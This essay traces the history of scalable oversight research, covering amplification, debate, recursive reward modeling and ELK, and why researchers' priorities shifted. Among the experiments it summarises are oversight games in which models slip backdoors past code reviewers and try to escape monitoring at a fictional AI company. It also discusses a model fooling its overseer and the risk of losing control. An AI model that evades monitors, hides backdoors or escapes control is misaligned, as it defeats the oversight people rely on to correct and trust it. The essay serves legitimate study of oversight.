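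Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people could improve the accuracy of a model that was better than they were at fact-checking. People and the model checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the people 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

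The researchers then tried nine kinds of help for the people who checked the uncertain sentences. Individual accuracy was 67.3% without help and 73.3% with the model's search results and selected quotations. When people saw two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate, accuracy was 64.9%, which wasn't significantly different from no help. When people saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. Parrish and colleagues had also found quotations more useful than arguments, though their tasks were different and humans wrote the arguments.

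With the quotations and a majority vote, people and the model together reached 91.3%. But in a later round, the people had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the model's verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep retesting methods of assistance as the people and the models changed.

### Passing trust up a chain

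All these tests involved a single step of oversight. Amplification and recursive reward modeling need many. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how a chain of such steps would perform. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to evade it. Every model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the opponent's rating is H and the overseer's is G, the overseer's chance of winning is

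1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer whose opponent is rated 400 points higher therefore wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, to see how much general ability helped in each role. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

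| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Who gains from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Both, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden flaw past a code reviewer | Both, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | The monitor | 9.4% |

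Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other games' figures are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games. The strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 general points apart, so the figures for a gap of 400 extend the trend beyond the data.

A chain of overseers divides a large capability gap into smaller ones. Suppose the final system is 500 general points stronger than the first overseer, and each general point adds one point to a model's rating, both as an overseer and as the system being overseen. Suppose also that the overseer has a 200-point advantage when both sides are equally capable. Overseeing the final system directly, the first overseer is 500 − 200 = 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the first overseer starts with a system only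 250 general points stronger and is 50 points behind. If that works, the newly trusted model oversees the final system at the same 50-point disadvantage.

| Steps in the chain | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Adding steps makes each one easier, but all of them have to succeed. Two steps work best here, but they are barely better than one.

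Chains do much better in games that strongly favor the overseer. If the overseer has a 1,200-point advantage at equal ability and the final system is 1,500 points stronger in general ability, a single step again succeeds 15% of the time, but a chain of three succeeds 95% of the time. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, adding steps generally makes failure more likely. The case for chains therefore depends on the assumption Leike had defended, that checking work is easier than producing it. In Backdoor Code, the reviewer started with such an advantage but lost it as the models became more capable, because stronger attackers more often produced working backdoors, though these were no harder to detect.

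Engels and colleagues calculated the results for these chains by multiplying the results of single games, without running the chains themselves. This assumes that the steps are independent and that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins. In practice, a model that had fooled its overseer could help its successor do the same. The models were also told to deceive but not trained to, so a system that had learned to evade oversight might deceive better. Developers would have to succeed again with each new generation of AI. If each generation carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven generations.

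### What researchers have yet to try

Of these experiments, the four games came closest to testing repeated oversight, and they involved no training. Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and market making among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. They probably mean the complete methods, since OpenAI tested parts of recursive reward modeling with its book summaries and code critic.

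There is also little sign of these protocols in everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. This is a passing remark in a review of earlier work, made without a survey of laboratories, and laboratories don't publish everything about how they train their models. But it is consistent with what Google DeepMind published two months earlier, when Kenton and colleagues called their debate training "an encouraging early step" and listed the problems they still had to solve.

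Developers do use simpler forms of AI supervision. Elasky and colleagues report that developers often train models partly on ratings from other language models, with no critic arguing against the answer. Models also review one another's work outside training. *Comprehension Audits* cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that by 2026 automatic reviews checked Anthropic's code and people stepped in only for exceptions. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, as writing that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output.

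This resembles a single amplification step. Whether it catches serious mistakes probably depends on the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified for AI judges: the reviewing model has to notice errors that the person would miss, and the person has to check what it reports. The second condition may already be unmet in some cases, since another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

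## Why priorities changed: the cases compared

By 2026, developers were letting models check each other's work, but apparently without the full procedures researchers had designed for this. Those procedures had different histories.

| Proposal | Main backers | Why it might keep up with unrestricted AI | Objection that mattered most | What its backers did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Christiano, with Ought testing whether people can split up problems | The finished model should cost no more to run than an ordinary one | A tree of people may never work out what an ordinary model learns from data | Christiano looked for ways to get at that knowledge, and Ought built Elicit |
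| Debate | Irving, Christiano, Barnes | It changes only the reward, so developers can use any kind of network | An honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long false argument | Irving kept working on it, and Barnes moved to testing models for dangerous abilities |
| Recursive reward modeling (RRM) | Leike | The model can use ideas that no person would have had | A strong model might hide flaws from its weaker judges | Leike made it part of OpenAI's alignment plan |
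| Imitative generalization | Christiano, Barnes | People can use what a network learns from data | Nobody could write that knowledge down in a form people can use | Christiano restated the problem as ELK |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | Christiano, Cotra, Xu | Developers train the system as usual and add an honest reporter | A reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway can pass the same tests | The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to mathematical explanations of networks |

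The last row is a problem rather than a method, but it took over the attention that amplification had received. Christiano appears in four of the five rows, so part of the field's apparent change of mind was his own. He was also unusually influential. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls him the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, though it also expresses strong skepticism about his later mathematical work. Few people moved with him at first. Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links* describes ARC as a two-person organization when it released its work on ELK.

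### What Leike and Christiano thought had happened

In July 2023, in a discussion of OpenAI's new Superalignment team, Wei Dai asked whether OpenAI still planned to use debate and amplification. It seemed to Dai, from a distance, that interest in both methods outside OpenAI had waned a lot over the previous three years.

Dai suggested two explanations. The decline seemed to coincide with the publication of the obfuscated arguments problem, which might have made people less optimistic. Or researchers might have seen that OpenAI, and probably DeepMind, were already working on these methods, and chosen more neglected ideas.

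Leike replied that OpenAI would continue with them. He expected scalable oversight to be a large part of aligning a roughly human-level research model, because it could produce very precise training signals. The rest would come from methods such as studying how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, automating interpretability and trying to make models misbehave.

He didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or RRM would scale indefinitely, and he expected it would be a while before the problem held up alignment research. His best guess was that people had lost interest in toy tasks and experiments with human participants, while language models weren't yet good enough to do much more than write critiques. OpenAI had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4.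 He added that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate, but that most people working on it rarely posted on the forums Dai was reading.

Christiano thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that these arguments were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems, and he doubted that they had influenced most people's choice of research. Work on decomposition and debate had mostly run into what he called "more boring practical issues".

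He also disputed that the work had declined. He wrote that many people were working on decomposition and that it was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the laboratories. He thought it made less sense for people outside the laboratories, because it benefits a lot from large models. His main regret was that "working on this for GPT-3 was premature".

Neither Leike nor Christiano had surveyed anyone, and both had a stake in the answer. Leike was starting a team that relied on these methods, and Christiano had left them to work on theory. But Christiano doubted that the post on obfuscated arguments had been influential, even though he had helped write it and so had more reason than most to think it had. Both were well placed to know what the laboratories were doing, but less so to know why independent researchers had moved on.

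### Theoretical objections

The dates give some support to Dai's first explanation, but several changes began too early for it to explain. Christiano believed by early 2018 that amplification needed new ingredients, and he published his argument about inaccessible information six months before he and Barnes published their post on obfuscated arguments in December 2020. Ought had stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and announced Elicit in October 2020, so the December post can't explain its decision.

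The immediate reaction was also fairly mild. Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, discussed the problem within weeks. Shah called it challenging and agreed that it affected amplification, but wasn't sure it would matter in practice, because whatever methods researchers used to make models more robust might also deal with it. Shah was very confused about the question and wanted more work on it, which gave researchers little reason to abandon debate.

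A year later, Nanda's introduction to the field, *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021), still counted amplification and debate among the three most prominent plans for building safe advanced AI. The third was Stuart Russell's plan, in which an AI system starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behavior.

But an idea can stay prominent after most people have stopped working on it. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished longer version, Nanda knew of Barnes as the main person working on debate and believed that Ought no longer ran experiments on factored cognition. Nanda had also often heard that a problem that stops one of these methods from producing safe AI would probably stop the others, but hadn't seen anyone defend this publicly.

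The written case against amplification was especially thin. Dai noted in 2023 that no one seemed to have published a version of the obfuscated arguments problem for amplification. Barnes and Christiano had outlined the idea, but anyone who gave up on amplification because of this problem was relying on a short argument by analogy with debate.

So theory explains Christiano's own move well, since he said so and his posts show him working from one objection to the next. Most other people left no clear testimony, and the dates don't clearly match either.

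### Models that were too weak, then useful without any of this

Christiano's regret about GPT-3 suggests a more practical explanation. To take part in a debate, a model has to follow a long argument, notice a subtle mistake and explain it to the judge. To help with amplification, it has to answer subquestions reliably enough for a person to combine the answers. If a model can't do these things, researchers can learn about the model from a failed experiment, but little about the method.

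One difficulty is that models were even weaker in 2018, when hopes for these methods were high. But researchers could still learn something then by using people in place of models. By 2020, they had tried this with SAT questions, programming puzzles, movie reviews and physics problems. More such trials would have taken a lot of human time, and a better model might soon have made them obsolete. This fits Leike's account, in which the experiments with people lost their appeal before the ones with models became practical.

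If this explanation is right, experiments should also have picked up again as models improved, and they did. The debate experiments of 2022 used human writers. By 2024, several groups were having models argue with each other, and in 2026 Google DeepMind trained a model on the verdicts of a judge who had heard the model's critic. This return would be harder to understand if researchers had given up on debate for theoretical reasons, because the theoretical problem was still only partly solved.

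Ordinary human feedback became more attractive during the same years. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, too late to have started a decline that Dai dated to about 2020, but researchers had already seen what the method could do. Nanda's longer draft points to two earlier OpenAI papers on using people's judgments to train models to summarize text. Performance rose significantly after the researchers worked more closely with the contractors and paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, which gave the contractors a reason to work carefully.

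That improvement came from managing human judges better, without amplification's tree of assistants or debate's opponent. Laboratories had little reason to build anything more complicated as long as such simple changes kept improving the training signal. Success with simple feedback probably prolonged the loss of interest in debate and amplification, even if it didn't cause it.

### Inner alignment

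A different explanation is that researchers came to think that better judging solved the wrong half of the problem, since it does little about inner alignment. The timing fits well, as Hubinger and colleagues described the danger of inner misalignment in June 2019, and Hubinger's comparison in May 2020 added a second safeguard to every method.

The landscape reviews also show the concern growing. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), includes a table of 24 groups and research directions. Eight focused at least partly on inner alignment, deception or something similar, and three at least partly on scalable oversight. Larsen, who wrote most of the overview, objected that OpenAI's approach dealt almost entirely with outer alignment, and couldn't see how it would prevent deception.

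Larsen was more hopeful about Conjecture, a startup that planned to speed up alignment research with models trained only to predict text. One reason was that Larsen thought methods such as amplification and RRM would produce agents with goals of their own, which would increase the dangers that inner alignment research addresses.

But Hubinger, the researcher best known for raising this concern, didn't abandon amplification. According to Larsen and Lifland, he was still working in 2022 on his check for myopia, with HCH as the standard for the model's answers. The check was meant to add a safeguard to amplification. And neither Leike nor Christiano mentioned inner alignment when they explained in 2023 why amplification had declined, although Dai's question gave them an obvious chance to.

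Concerns about inner alignment probably influenced what newcomers chose to work on more than they influenced the original backers. Someone who joined the field in 2021 could read that every method for better supervision needed a second technique to address inner alignment, and that nobody had a strong candidate. Finding that technique would have seemed more urgent than improving supervision.

### People changed jobs, and the methods went with them

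Around the end of 2020, most of OpenAI's safety team left. Many of them, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic, while Christiano founded ARC. The post on obfuscated arguments appeared around the same time, so if the decline dates from that post, it also dates from the breakup of the team that had run the debate trials.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the original debate paper together, but by 2022 Irving was at DeepMind, Christiano at ARC and Amodei at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, had co-founded Redwood Research. Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, the reverse of Irving's move.

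The methods largely followed these moves, as Larsen and Lifland's estimates for 2022 show:

| Organization | Staff | Work listed for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers | Human feedback and RRM, then automating alignment research |
| DeepMind | 20 to 25 people on two alignment teams | Many projects, including debate |
| Anthropic | About 35 technical staff | Interpretability, training helpful and harmless models, using models to assist alignment research |
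| Redwood Research | 12 to 15 research staff | Interpretability and adversarial training |
| Ought | 10 employees | Supervising process, tools for researchers |
| ARC | 3 researchers | ELK, testing whether models could seek power |

Debate started at OpenAI and RRM at DeepMind. After their first authors switched labs, DeepMind was working on debate and OpenAI on RRM. This suggests that the choice of method depended heavily on a few individuals, and less on a shared judgment about which was best.

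Amplification had no comparable advocate. None of the 24 entries in the table listed it by name as current work, although OpenAI and Ought were both using decomposition. Christiano had moved on to ELK, and Barnes was at ARC creating a dataset to measure how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully. If Barnes was the main person working on debate with human participants, as Nanda's draft suggests, Barnes's move to ARC could explain much of what outsiders saw as declining interest in debate.

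Evaluations of this kind soon became a major line of work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (November 2023) begins its list of agendas with attempts to understand existing models, and the first of these is testing whether a model has a certain ability or a tendency to misbehave. The idea is that developers need to know a model's abilities to choose suitable security measures, and a new model usually has some they haven't yet discovered. Such tests can reveal danger even if nobody has found a good way to supervise the model.

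### What outsiders couldn't see

Dai judged interest partly from the AI Alignment Forum and people's public statements about their work. That made sense in 2018, when Christiano argued with critics on the forum at length. It worked less well once much of the research had moved into companies that had products to build and other places to publish.

One commenter on Larsen and Lifland's overview admitted to not knowing much about DeepMind's technical alignment work. A member of DeepMind's safety team replied that "we do a lot of stuff" and listed projects going back to late 2020. Larsen and Lifland had also asked for more information about DeepMind, and they revised their entry after Shah, who worked there, sent a summary that included unpublished research.

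The field was also growing quickly. At least nine of the 24 groups and directions in the table had started in 2021 or 2022, and none was listed with amplification or debate as its current approach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 of 20 researchers worked on these two methods in 2020 and 15 of 100 did in 2022. Five more people would be working on the methods, but their share of the field would have fallen from half to 15%, and a reader of the forum would see mostly other topics.

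Nobody can check how accurate this is without comparable counts from both years. Larsen and Lifland wrote in 2022 that there was no good source on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. Their table gives rough staff numbers for whole organizations, often with question marks, and doesn't break them down by method. Nanda's reviews describe ideas and some of the people behind them, but give no headcounts. There is therefore much better evidence that public discussion changed than that total effort did.

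The explanations that best fit both the dates and the testimony are weak models, the breakup of OpenAI's team and the move into laboratories. They also reinforced one another. If an experiment needs a model that only a few companies have, researchers must either join one of those companies or find another topic.

### Three different reasons to stop

People who said that amplification or debate "doesn't work" could have meant at least three things: that the method won't scale to systems of unlimited ability, that it won't help with the next few generations of systems, or that researchers outside the big laboratories should work on something else. The evidence for each claim is different.

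By 2023, Leike and Christiano agreed on the first. Leike had never expected unlimited scaling. Barnes and Christiano had once hoped for something close to it but came to doubt it after the physics trials, though they still thought debate might handle some arguments too large for unaided people.

A method that helps a manager check two million lines of code is useful even if it would fail on two billion. Neither Leike nor Christiano thought obfuscated arguments were likely to stop such methods from helping with systems somewhat more capable than people. Later debate experiments give mixed support for that view, since the gains were often small and depended on the judge.

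Dai questioned whether skeptics should bear the burden of proof. In practice, they had to produce a convincing objection to get a laboratory to change its plans, but Dai thought the laboratories should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years. If the method failed, they might be close to building a very capable system with no way to align it. Dai had also looked for arguments that HCH would give good answers even though human reasoning is unreliable, and had found few.

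The time a safety method adds to development also matters. Larsen thought there was about an 80% chance that making the first advanced AI system safe would add more than a year. A delay that long would erase a developer's six-month lead, even if the method worked perfectly.

The third claim depends on what a particular researcher can add. Christiano pointed out that everyone who builds AI is interested in finding ways to turn more computing into better answers without making a system less aligned, so companies might do this work without help from alignment researchers. He thought people could reasonably disagree about this, but still considered progress on it one of the main things that would determine whether advanced AI kills us. He therefore saw a case for alignment researchers to push it further and sooner than companies would on their own.

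Lifland, who had worked at Ought, made a rough estimate that mixes these questions. Lifland gave a 10% chance that systems supervised step by step would be competitive with ones trained on final results. If so, there was a 3% chance that they would also be enough safer to matter, and then a 1% chance that Ought would build advanced AI or strongly influence whoever did. Together, that is about one chance in 33,000. The method alone has a 0.3% chance on these figures, and the estimate of one small organization's influence makes the total a hundred times smaller. Lifland thought the work might still be worth funding, given the stakes, but didn't consider it among the most promising approaches.

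A later forum discussion about training new researchers centered on the same distinction. One participant imagined two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on ELK, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces small results that make him feel he is making progress. The implied criticism is that Bob has chosen a problem he can work on and is ignoring the reasons debate won't be enough.

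A reply called this far too confident, because nobody had proved that either approach must fail. Even if both were proved to fail in the worst case, they might still work in useful special cases. For example, no known method can quickly find the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but some restricted versions of the problem are easy. The reply cited Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate experiments as progress that nobody would have made if they had treated the theoretical objections as final.

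Christiano's practical reason for leaving this work to the laboratories has also weakened. In 2020, few people outside OpenAI could train a model like GPT-3. In the 2026 debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, three of the five pairings used models that anyone can download.
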